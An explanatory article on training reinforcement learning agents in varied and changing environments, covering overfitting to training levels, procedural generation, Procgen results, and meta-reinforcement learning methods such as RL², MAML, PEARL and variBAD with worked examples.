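# Training reinforcement learning agents in changing environments so that they adapt instead of memorising

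## What does it mean for a training environment to keep changing?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent receives an observation of its environment and picks an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number, the reward, and the agent picks again. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights (its numerical settings) so that actions leading to high reward become more likely. The environment is everything outside the agent, including the mechanism that computes the reward. It may be a video game, a physics simulator with a robot in it, or a real kitchen.

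For a long time, researchers mostly trained and tested a policy in the same environment, although other branches of machine learning routinely keep test data separate from training data. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives two standard benchmarks as examples, the Atari games and the MuJoCo physics tasks. Policies from these benchmarks often did badly after slight changes to the environment, and many failed when only the random seed for the starting conditions was new. The natural remedy is to keep changing the environment during training, but "changing" can mean several things, and they require different abilities from the agent.

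### From one environment to a family

The usual mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. One run from a starting state to an end is an episode. The return is the total reward in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. If the agent observes only part of the state (for example, a camera image but not the masses of the objects in it), the process is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The best policy may then need a memory of earlier observations.

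A contextual MDP is a family of such processes with an added variable, the context, that determines which one the agent is in. The context can be the mass of a box, the layout of a maze, the rules of a game, or the seed number from which a program generates all of these. Each context gives one concrete instance, called a level, and the probabilities of the contexts make up the task distribution. In the definition that Kirk and colleagues use, the context may change between episodes but never within one. Their example is medical treatment, where the patient is the context because patients react differently to the same drug. The agent may or may not observe the context. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), the context is a physical property, such as gravity or friction, that the agent never observes and has to infer from its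 past interactions.

Two techniques supply most of the variety. In procedural generation, a program uses random inputs to produce levels that would otherwise be designed by hand. In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games from the company OpenAI, a single seed fixes the whole level, and the standard protocol trains a policy for 25 million steps on 200 levels before testing it on the full range. Domain randomisation draws the environment's parameters, such as friction, lighting or surface texture, at random from a fixed distribution in each training episode. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) suggests that, with enough variation in the simulator, the real world may look like one more variation. The paper tested this on an object detector, not a full control policy. The detector trained only on simulated images with unrealistic random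 textures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, accurately enough to guide a robot's grasp in a cluttered scene.

Training environments have tended to vary in some ways much more than others. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued in 2021, 76% varied the starting state (which includes the layout) and 53% the appearance. Only 36% varied the reward and 35% the dynamics, meaning how the world responds to an action. Layouts and colours are easier to program. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) report that environments are rapidly becoming easier to generate, thanks to faster simulators, code-writing language models and world models that produce an environment from a prompt, though they think reward functions are still hard to design in bulk.

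### Three timescales of change

The slowest kind of change happens over the course of training. A curriculum is a rule that changes the task distribution as training proceeds, for instance by moving from small mazes to large ones. In *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) write the distribution over levels at training iteration *k* as *p<sub>k</sub>*. Under domain randomisation, *p<sub>k</sub>* stays the same throughout training, while an adaptive curriculum keeps revising it based on the agent's results.

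A faster kind of change happens between episodes. Each episode uses a new level, which stays fixed until the episode ends. Procgen and most domain randomisation work this way.

The environment can also change within a lifetime, which is the period of one or more episodes over which the agent keeps its memory. For example, a floor may become wet while a robot is crossing it, or the rule for earning reward may reverse halfway through. In *Wavelet Predictive Representations for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the task switches at irregular times within an episode. Run and Ding (2026) explain in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* why this is a separate problem. While the task stays the same, more experience usually gives the agent more evidence about it. After a change, that experience may mislead the agent, but it may become useful again if the old conditions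 return. The agent therefore has to judge which of its memories still apply.

Researchers call all of these settings "non-stationary", which causes confusion. For example, an agent may meet a new maze every episode while the distribution from which the trainer draws the mazes stays the same. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, hold that a sequence of training tasks drawn from a stationary distribution is "not really non-stationary". Formally, we can treat the context as part of the state, so that the whole family of mazes becomes a single POMDP whose state is the pair (which maze, where in the maze). Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, use this construction for meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent across many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one quickly. Each episode of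 the larger POMDP is the agent's entire lifetime in one sampled task.

The construction also covers change within a lifetime, because any source of non-stationarity can go into the unobserved part of the state, as *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) notes. The difficulty remains, but it now lies in tracking a hidden part of the world rather than in dealing with a world that changes. Khetarpal and colleagues regard the two descriptions as complementary views of one problem. The redescription also doesn't give a trainer any experience of changes that the training process never produced.

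"Non-stationary" can also describe the data that reach the learner. Even on a fixed set of levels, a policy visits different states as it improves, so Obando-Ceron and colleagues call ordinary deep reinforcement learning non-stationary. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) count a shift only when one of the mechanisms that generate the interaction has changed, so the agent's own learning does not qualify. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule are not a shift either, but replacing that rule with random moves is. This convention is more useful for judging what a policy can cope with, because it ties the claim to a mechanism that an experimenter can name and alter.

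### Two buttons

A toy case shows what an agent must learn under each kind of training. The agent gets ten presses on two buttons that look identical. One button always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. There are two possible worlds, one where the left button gives the reward and one where the right button does.

Suppose training takes place only in the left-paying world. The agent learns to press left every time and scores 10. If we swap the buttons, it scores 0, because it has memorised an answer. A second agent flips a coin before each press. This fixed compromise averages 5 in either world. A third agent presses one button at random, stays with it as long as it pays, and switches whenever it does not. Half the time the first guess is right and it scores 10. Otherwise it loses one press and scores 9, so it averages 9.5 in both worlds.

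| Agent | Left pays | Right pays | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Flips a coin each time | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Keeps or switches | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The last column shows that if both worlds are equally likely, the memoriser does as well on average as the coin-flipper. So does every other policy that ignores the outcomes of earlier presses. An agent that presses left with probability *q* earns 10*q* in one world and 10(1 − *q*) in the other, which averages to 5 whatever *q* is. Only a policy that uses those outcomes can do better, and it can average at most 9.5 because the first press is always a guess. In the left-paying world alone, however, the memoriser beats the third agent by half a point, so training only there gives the agent no incentive to learn the switching rule.

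This example also shows the difference between the timescales. If the left button pays for the first half of training and the right button for the second, the change happens across training, and an agent with no memory can cope by unlearning one habit and learning the other. If one of the two worlds is drawn at random for each set of ten presses, the change happens between episodes, which favours the keep-or-switch agent. If the buttons swap after the fifth press, the change happens within a lifetime. The keep-or-switch agent then loses one more press and averages 8.5. An agent that chose a button after its first press and never reconsidered would average 4.5, although the two agents behave identically when the buttons don't swap within a lifetime.

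Real systems show the same patterns. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained networks with memory to choose between two levers, each of which gave a reward with some probability. They drew a new pair of probabilities for each episode of 100 pulls, and froze the weights before testing. In one set of experiments, the two probabilities always added up to one, so pulling either lever gave information about both, as with the buttons. In a simpler set, the probabilities were unrelated. When they withheld the reward signal from the network's inputs in this simpler set, performance fell to chance, the same level as the coin-flipper's.

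Robotics provides an example of the fixed compromise. Grigsby and colleagues explain that an agent that cannot estimate which dynamics and which reward it currently faces learns an average policy, which is generally not the best one for any particular task. They trained controllers for a simulated humanoid to follow recorded human movements, with and without random wind and changes in gravity. In conditions like those of training, the controller trained with the full range of disturbances had an average joint-position error of 132.7, against 117.2 for one trained without any. Adding a component that inferred the current dynamics from recent experience reduced the error to 121.5, recovering about 70% of the loss. Outside the training range, the controller trained without disturbances did worst, with an error of 194.7, compared with 151.6 for the one trained with them and 145.9 for the version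 that also inferred the dynamics. Training with disturbances therefore gave up some precision in familiar conditions for a good deal of robustness in unfamiliar ones, and inferring the dynamics improved on that compromise in both.

### Two tests of transfer

How well a policy transfers depends partly on how much experience of the new task it gets before grading starts. A zero-shot test grades its first attempt, with no prior training on the new level and no data from it. A few-shot test gives it a few attempts first. Beck and colleagues define the "shot" as the number of free exploratory episodes before returns begin to count. The score also depends heavily on what counts as one attempt. If each button press is a separate episode, the keep-or-switch agent's zero-shot score is 0.5, the same as the coin-flipper's, and its skill appears only from the second attempt on. If the ten presses form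 one episode, its zero-shot score is 9.5. Kirk and colleagues' zero-shot setting permits a policy with memory to adapt in this way within the single test episode. The similar phrase "zero-shot RL" instead refers to a method that receives a large set of reward-labelled data about the new objective before it acts.

The other choice is where the test levels come from. They may be new levels from the training distribution, as when Procgen tests a policy on unseen mazes from the same generator that produced its training mazes. A good score shows that the policy did not merely memorise its training levels. The test levels may also lie outside the training distribution, as when a policy trained at friction values between 0.5 and 1.0 is tested at 1.5, or when a policy trained in a simulator is tested on a real robot. Some tests fall in between, such as having a robot handle a heavy box on a smooth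 floor after training only with heavy boxes on rough floors and light boxes on smooth ones. Researchers cannot set up such tests with a generator that exposes only a seed, so Kirk and colleagues recommend pairing procedural generation with parameters that the experimenter can control.

The generalisation gap, a common summary figure, is the return on training levels minus the return on test levels. It should be read alongside the return itself, because an agent that chooses its actions by flipping a coin has a gap of zero. Success outside the training distribution also depends on what changed. Wibowo and colleagues examined published benchmarks and small grid-world experiments, and found that the ranking of methods varied with the part of the environment that had shifted. No method came first under every kind of shift.

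Even the keep-or-switch rule does poorly outside a certain range of conditions. When the better button gives a reward six times in ten and the worse one four times in ten, the rule still abandons the better button after every unrewarded press. Over ten presses it averages 5.18 rewards, compared with 5 for flipping a coin and 6 for always pressing the better button.

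## How much variety does it take before an agent stops memorising levels?

An agent can easily meet both possible worlds of the two-button example in training, but a level generator can produce millions of levels, most of which the agent will never see. To find out whether agents have learned the game or only their training levels, researchers train separate agents on 100 levels, 1,000 levels and so on, and measure the generalisation gap of each. In the experiments below, closing the gap took from about 1,000 to about 100,000 levels, depending on the game and the network.

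### Counting levels

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents to collect some objects and avoid others in small grid mazes, where the highest possible score was 2.1. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 mazes, and in every case the best agents reached the maximum on their training mazes. On new mazes of the simplest type, these agents scored −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

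In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built a platform game called CoinRun, in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to a coin that is always at the far end of the level. They trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels, and one on an unlimited supply, of which it saw about two million. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. The table shows the percentage of levels completed by agents with a 3-layer or a 15-layer image-processing network.

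| Training levels | 3-layer: training | 3-layer: new | 15-layer: training | 15-layer: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

For the 15-layer network, 4,000 levels nearly closed the gap. Two other games in the same paper required more levels. In one of them, RandomMazes, the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it. The gap there was still almost 12 points with 16,000 levels, fell to about one point with 64,000, and disappeared with 128,000.

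In the third game, CoinRun-Platforms, the agent searches a large level for several coins. Agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With 25,600 levels, both scores were 12.2. Agents with unlimited levels scored about 15.9 on both, so more variety still helped long after the gap between training and new levels had closed. The training score fell to 10.4 with 1,600 levels before rising again. Probably 1,600 levels were too many to memorise in the time available and too few to teach the general skill. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the later rise to an implicit curriculum, in which a large set of levels teaches skills that carry over from one training level to another.

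The Procgen suite extended the experiment to 16 games. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. Agents strongly overfitted small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones.

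The same paper also reports an experiment in which agents played the levels in a fixed order and had to finish each one to reach the next. They became competent at the first several levels, but when the levels were shuffled, it became clear that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. In eight of the games, PPO was also trained on a single level chosen because random actions almost never reach a reward there. It still scored zero after 200 million steps. Variety therefore helps an agent to get started as well as to generalise, since some levels in a large set are easy enough to solve by accident.

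### What the agent memorises

The crudest way to memorise a level is to store a list of actions and replay it regardless of what is on the screen. This works well in games that always unfold the same way. Zhang and colleagues cite a program called Brute, which searches for good action sequences and at one time beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. Researchers often add randomness to defeat such programs, for example by starting the agent in a random place or by making the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time ("sticky actions").

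Zhang and colleagues added random starts, sticky actions or both to their training mazes, but agents that failed on new mazes still scored highly on the training ones, so neither measure exposed the memorisation. A neural network chooses each action from what it currently observes, so it can recover from a small displacement in a maze it was trained on. It has memorised something closer to a set of directions for every part of the maze than to a single route.

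Another of their experiments shows that the agent can recognise individual levels. In each training maze, they flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability one half, then kept the rewards fixed. An object's appearance then gave no clue to its value, so an agent could score well only by identifying the maze from its layout and remembering which objects were good there. Agents still scored 2.1 on 100 such mazes and 2.0 on 1,000. With 10,000 mazes the score fell to 1.2, which suggests that the network was running out of capacity. All of these agents scored below zero on new mazes.

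### Why a visible level is partly hidden

Memorising would do less harm if the agent behaved sensibly on levels it did not recognise. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) explains why standard training gives it no incentive to do so. In the paper's example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters. It can read a hand-drawn map of the zoo or peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. The map works better in the training zoos, because the robot can learn every map perfectly. In a new zoo, peeking works better unless the robot reads unfamiliar maps correctly more than 95% of the time.

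The map contains everything the robot needs, so by the usual definition the problem is fully observable. What the robot lacks is knowledge of how to read a new map. Ghosh and colleagues express this with Bayesian probability. After training on a limited set of levels *D*, many different decision processes *M* are consistent with what the agent has seen, and they disagree about the levels it has not seen. Each has a probability *P*(*M* | *D*). The "epistemic POMDP" is an imaginary game in which every episode begins with a random draw of one *M* from this distribution. The agent sees the ordinary state but not which *M* it is in. If the prior beliefs are right, the expected return of a policy π on the real test equals its expected return in this game:

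*J*<sub>test</sub>(π) = E<sub>*M* ~ *P*(*M* | *D*)</sub> [*J*<sub>*M*</sub>(π)]

The best policy for new levels is therefore the best policy for a partially observable problem, which in general needs memory. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrate this with a task in which the agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses its label until it is right, losing one point for each wrong guess. Suppose that, given the agent's training, a new picture has a probability of 0.8 of being a shirt and 0.2 of being a coat. An agent with memory guesses "shirt" and then, if wrong, "coat", for an average of 0.2 wrong guesses. A memoryless agent that always picks the likelier label will repeat "shirt" forever on one such picture in five. It can avoid this by guessing at random. The best probabilities are proportional to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2, which means guessing "shirt" two-thirds of the time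 and "coat" one-third. The agent then averages 0.8 wrong guesses, four times as many as the agent with memory.

All three agents score the same on the training pictures because they know the labels and are right first time, so training never requires them to recover from a mistake. When Ghosh and colleagues ran a standard algorithm on the task, the agent did repeat its wrong guesses. It scored worse on new pictures than variants that ruled out failed labels or guessed at random after the first failure.

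Learning the best policy for each possible world and combining them can also fail. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 in world A and −2 in world B, a second action gives the reverse, and a third always gives 0. If the worlds are equally likely and the agent has no memory, the third action is best on average, although it isn't the best in either world. Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere can fail too, because the agent should act decisively in mazes like those it knows and explore only where it is unsure.

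Ghosh and colleagues turned the argument into a method called LEEP. It trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels, penalises them for disagreeing, and combines them in a way that keeps any action at least one of them favours. With 200 training levels, LEEP beat PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 levels of the game Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below that of the random policy it started from, which did not happen with LEEP.

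These results support the part of the argument about randomness more than the part about memory, since LEEP's policies have no memory. In Procgen's standard games, Cobbe and colleagues found that policies with memory did about as well as those without, though they had designed the games to need little of it. The argument also weakens as the number of training levels grows, because the agent has less to be unsure about, just as the robot would learn to read any map if it trained in enough zoos.

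### Alternatives to more levels

A better network can partly make up for a shortage of training levels. After training on 500 CoinRun levels, the 15-layer network completed 80.3% of new levels. The 3-layer network needed between 4,000 and 8,000 training levels to do as well, at least eight times as many. With only 100 training levels, however, the two networks performed the same on new levels, so a better network apparently needs a certain amount of variety before it helps.

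Cobbe and colleagues also tested several forms of regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, on 500 CoinRun levels. They penalised large weights, switched off random parts of the network during training (dropout), rescaled its internal signals (batch normalisation), and covered parts of the image with randomly coloured rectangles (a form of image augmentation). All four improved generalisation. Combining three of them was only slightly better than using one, which suggests that they correct much the same fault. Making the agent's actions more random during training helped more than any of these, but it slowed learning, so the researchers doubled the number of training steps. Even after these results, *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) still treated an agent trained on unlimited CoinRun levels as the gold standard.

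How well an agent generalises depends on its network's design as well as its size. In the Procgen experiments, wider versions of the 15-layer network generalised better, while the 3-layer network almost completely failed to train. But in *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) obtained a 17% higher score on new Procgen levels with 35% fewer parameters by adding one step to the 15-layer network. The added step averages each final feature map (a grid recording where in the image a feature appears) into a single number, so the network depends less on exactly where an object is. In the easy version of the games, the original network was only slightly behind on training levels but further behind on new ones. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with 1,000 training mazes, a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, scored 2.0 on new mazes,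 compared with 1.6 for a network without that structure.

### Procgen scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the test with 200 training levels, for example in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026). *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a significant gap remains between PPO's training and test scores in every Procgen game.

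Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, adds a comparison that earlier work usually left out, the score of an agent that presses buttons at random on the same levels. These are the results for the three games in which Keshari trained PPO for the standard 25 million steps:

| Game | Random play, new levels | PPO, training levels | PPO, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.7 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
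| FruitBot | −2.7 | 26.9 | 21.0 |
| Heist | 3.2 | 6.9 | 3.0 |

In StarPilot, a shooting game, most of the agent's skill transfers to new levels. In Heist, the agent has to find keys in a maze and open locks to reach a gem. It completes about 69% of its training levels but only 30% of new ones, and random play completes about 32%, so none of its skill measurably transfers. A small gap between scores on training and new levels can also be misleading. In CoinRun, Keshari's agents scored 5.7 out of 10 on both after 8 million steps, but an agent that cannot see the screen can score about 5.

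How an agent picks its actions at test time also matters. In the game Miner, agents that sampled actions from the policy's probabilities scored 5.9 on new levels. When the same networks always took their most probable action, they scored 0.6, below the 1.2 of random play. This looks like the repeated wrong guess in the clothing task, and Keshari suggests that such agents may get stuck repeating a failing path. But always taking the most probable action also cut the score on training levels from 7.5 to 1.2, so unfamiliar levels can't fully explain the drop. These agents had only a third of the standard training, and in FruitBot, always taking the most probable action worked better than sampling.

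*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) describes Maze and Heist as the hardest Procgen games for generalisation, where most earlier methods do only slightly better than a random walk. The experimenters hid some of the information from human players, which forced them to explore, and trained a policy to imitate 4,000 of their attempts at 200 levels. On new levels, that policy did better than one trained to imitate players who could see everything.

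## How can a network with fixed weights go on learning after training?

An agent that guesses "shirt", finds that it was wrong and then guesses "coat" has improved by remembering its first guess, without any change to its weights. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) applies the same idea to longer stretches of experience and harder tasks. During training, the weights come to encode a learning procedure, which keeps running in the network's memory after the weights stop changing.

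### Training on whole lifetimes

Two groups published nearly the same method in November 2016. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang and colleagues both trained recurrent networks, which pass a set of numbers called the hidden state from each step to the next. RL² works as follows:

1. Draw a task at random from the task distribution and clear the hidden state.
2. At every step, give the network the current observation, its own previous action, the reward for that action, and a signal showing whether an episode has just ended.
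3. When an episode ends, start another in the same task without clearing the hidden state. The lifetime is over after a set number of episodes.
4. After a batch of lifetimes, adjust the weights to increase the total reward per lifetime, then start again with new tasks.

The quantity that training maximises is

*J*(θ) = E<sub>*M* ~ *p*(*M*)</sub> E<sub>π<sub>θ</sub></sub> [ Σ<sub>*t*=0…*H*</sub> γ<sup>*t*</sup> *r*<sub>*t*</sub> ]

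where *M* is the task, *p*(*M*) the task distribution, θ the weights, *r<sub>t</sub>* the reward at step *t*, and γ a discount slightly below 1. The important term is *H*, which is the last step of the whole lifetime and not of a single episode. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes θ slowly, over many thousands of lifetimes. The hidden state changes at every step, both during training and afterwards. The name RL² refers to this use of one reinforcement learning algorithm to learn another.

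The formula has no separate term for exploration, but it still rewards it, because information gained early in a lifetime can increase later rewards. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this with eleven levers and lifetimes of five pulls. One of the first ten levers gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1, and the position of the good one changes between lifetimes. The eleventh lever gives between 0.1 and 1, and the amount indicates which lever is the good one (0.2 means the second, for instance). The eleventh lever gives 0.55 on average, less than the 1.4 expected from a random pull among the others. But an agent that pulls it once and then pulls the good lever four times collects 20.55 on average, while an agent that tries the first ten one by one and stays with the good one if it finds it averages 11. The trained network pulled the eleventh lever first and the good lever from then on.

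The same incentive works across episodes. Duan and colleagues trained an agent to find a target in small mazes from camera images, with two episodes per maze and a small penalty for every step. In new mazes, its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. Over three more episodes, the averages were between 42 and 44 steps, so the agent kept most of the improvement but made no further progress. Occasionally it forgot where the target was and searched the maze again. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly between runs.

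The procedure that the network learns can differ from the algorithm that trained it. In another of Wang and colleagues' tasks, one action leads to place A three times in four and to place B otherwise, and a second action does the reverse. One place usually gives a reward and the other rarely does. Suppose the agent takes the first action, lands in B by chance and gets a reward. A learner that repeats rewarded actions would take the first action again, but one that takes the probabilities into account would switch to the second, which leads to B more often. The trained network switched, even though the training algorithm has no model of the environment and works by reinforcing rewarded actions. Wang and colleagues note that this pattern has other possible explanations.

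### Acting on a belief

Probability theory sets a standard for how well any such agent could do. An agent that knows the task distribution can keep a belief *b<sub>t</sub>*(*M*), which is the probability that it is in task *M* given everything that has happened so far. Bayes' rule updates the belief after each step:

*b*<sub>*t*+1</sub>(*M*) ∝ *b*<sub>*t*</sub>(*M*) × *P*(*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>, *r*<sub>*t*+1</sub> | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, *M*)

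Here *s* is the state, *a* is the action, and ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to one. The agent raises the probability of tasks under which the latest outcome was likely and lowers the probability of the others.

*Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran, 2025) describes the resulting decision problem, called a Bayes-adaptive MDP. Its state is the pair (*s<sub>t</sub>*, *b<sub>t</sub>*), and its return covers the whole lifetime. The agent cannot observe which task it is in, but it can calculate its own belief, so the enlarged problem is fully observable if the agent can observe *s<sub>t</sub>*. Each action affects both the world and the belief. The Bayes-optimal policy takes both effects into account and has the highest expected return of any policy that starts with the same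 information.

As an example, suppose that the good one of the two buttons gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the bad one with probability 0.2. The agent's belief that the left button is the good one starts at 0.5. It presses left and gets a reward, so the new belief is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

A second reward from the left button raises the belief to about 0.94. If the third press gives nothing, the belief falls back to 0.8 and left is still the better choice, but the keep-or-switch agent would switch. Over ten presses, the Bayes-optimal agent averages 7.21 rewards and the keep-or-switch agent 6.62. An agent that knew the good button from the start would average 8.

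The Bayes-optimal agent in this task only needs to track the number of results favouring the left button minus the number favouring the right, and can ignore their order. Each reward from the left button or failure of the right one multiplies the odds in favour of left by four, and each opposite result divides them by four. Statisticians call a summary that keeps all the relevant information a sufficient statistic.

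The agent also never has to give up reward for information here, because both buttons are equally informative and the one more likely to be rewarded is always the best to press. With the eleven levers, the agent starts by giving each of the ten candidates a one in ten chance of being the right one. A single pull of the informative lever gives up some reward but identifies the right candidate with certainty, which is worth far more.

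An agent can do exact calculations like these only in small problems. An unfamiliar maze or robot could work in too many ways for the agent to list them all and update the probability of each.

### Why training approximates Bayes' rule

RL² has no explicit belief and never applies Bayes' rule, but its training still pushes the network towards the same behaviour. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. Suppose there are 1,000 training lifetimes with the two buttons, each beginning with a press of the left one. Left is the good button in 500 of them and gives a reward in about 400. In the other 500, it gives a reward in about 100. So about 500 lifetimes begin with a reward, and left is the good button in about 400 of those, or 80%. The network cannot tell these 500 apart, because it has seen the same thing in each, so the weights that earn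 the most reward across the group make it act as if left were good with probability 0.8. Because the tasks are sampled at random, the share of the group in which left is good approximates the Bayesian probability, and training can fit the network to it without calculating it.

The argument holds only if the network can represent the best strategy and its memory has room for the sufficient statistic. Training must also find the best weights, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". In lifetimes longer than those in training, the network is not guaranteed to update its memory correctly. The result is also optimal only for the task distribution used in training. Wang and colleagues found that networks trained on pairs of levers with linked probabilities did worse on unlinked levers than networks trained on unlinked ones.

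Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 tasks for which they could calculate the optimum. In ten, the network predicted the next outcome of a random process, such as tosses of a biased coin. The other four were two-lever problems. Each lifetime lasted 20 steps. After training, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the Bayes-optimal agent, and training runs that began with different weights converged on the same behaviour. Small as these problems were, each two-lever task took 100 million steps of training. Performance fell sharply when the researchers replaced the recurrent memory with a short window of recent steps.

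Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal workings of the trained agent and the Bayes-optimal agent. They trained one small network to translate the trained agent's hidden states into the statistics that the Bayes-optimal agent keeps, and another to translate in the opposite direction. They then checked whether the translated states still led to the right outputs. Translation into the Bayes-optimal agent's statistics worked very well, but the reverse was less accurate. They suspect that the trained agent keeps distinctions it doesn't need. For example, the sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the Bayes-optimal agent in the same state but may leave the trained agent in different ones. The evidence about internal structure is weaker than the evidence about behaviour, partly because the hidden states of untrained networks often translated about equally well.

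The match does not hold on some larger problems. Duan and colleagues compared RL² with the Gittins index, a method for choosing levers that is Bayes-optimal when the lifetime never ends, so another method could do slightly better in short lifetimes. The table shows average total rewards.

| Levers | Pulls | Random choice | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
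| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

In the hardest case, RL² fell about 5% short of the Gittins index. The same architecture matched the index when the researchers trained it to imitate that method's choices, so the network was capable of more, but reinforcement learning had failed to find the best weights. The pattern was similar in randomly generated environments with ten states and five actions, where RL² beat every hand-designed method over lifetimes of ten episodes but lost to the best of them over 100.

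### What changes when the agent meets a new task

RL² adapts entirely through changes in its hidden state. Other methods change something else, which affects how soon they can start adapting and how well they explore.

In MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), the weights themselves change. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, search for starting weights from which ordinary gradient descent learns quickly. For a task *i* with loss *L<sub>i</sub>* (here, the negative of the expected return), one step of size α gives

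θ′<sub>*i*</sub> = θ − α∇<sub>θ</sub>*L*<sub>*i*</sub>(θ)

Training then adjusts θ to minimise the sum of *L<sub>i</sub>*(θ′<sub>*i*</sub>) over the training tasks, so it favours starting weights that lead to good performance after the update. In tests, simulated running robots adapted to a new speed or direction after one update and improved further with more. Ordinary pretraining on the same tasks was sometimes worse than starting from random weights. However, each MAML update used 20 or 40 episodes of up to 200 steps. The agent could not adapt until it had collected them, whereas RL² can change its behaviour after a single reward.

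PEARL, introduced by Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019) in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, keeps the weights fixed and updates an explicit estimate of the task. It passes each recorded step (state, action, reward and next state) through an inference network and combines the results into a probability distribution over a vector *z* that describes the task. The agent draws one value of *z* and acts for a whole episode as if that guess were correct. It then updates the distribution with the new data and draws again.

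The researchers tested this on a simulated point robot that had to find a goal somewhere on a semicircle and received a reward only when it came close. The robot could try one possible location at a time and began to adapt after about five attempts on average. A version that used a single best estimate of *z* instead of a random draw could not solve the task.

Because PEARL separated inference from action, it could also train on data collected by earlier versions of its policy. On six sets of simulated robot tasks, it needed 20 to 100 times fewer training samples than earlier methods, including RL² and MAML.

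Acting on a random guess in this way, called posterior sampling, is not Bayes-optimal. If the agent guesses that one of the ten levers is the good one, its best action under that guess is to pull it. An agent that explored only by posterior sampling would therefore never pull the informative eleventh lever. When Wang and colleagues tested such a method for comparison, it searched through the ten levers.

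A method called variBAD avoids this problem by giving the policy the whole belief instead of one guess drawn from it. As Soufi Enavati and colleagues describe it, an inference network converts the agent's history into a distribution over a task vector, and learns by reconstructing the transitions and rewards the agent observed. The policy's training signal does not reach this network, because otherwise the belief might come to reflect whatever currently helps the policy instead of the task.

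Soufi Enavati and colleagues' own method infers the task from states and rewards, without the agent's actions, and they report faster adaptation on simulated robot-arm tasks. Leaving out the actions would not work with the two buttons, because the agent can't learn from a reward without knowing which button it pressed. But a robot's change of position usually reveals much about what it did.

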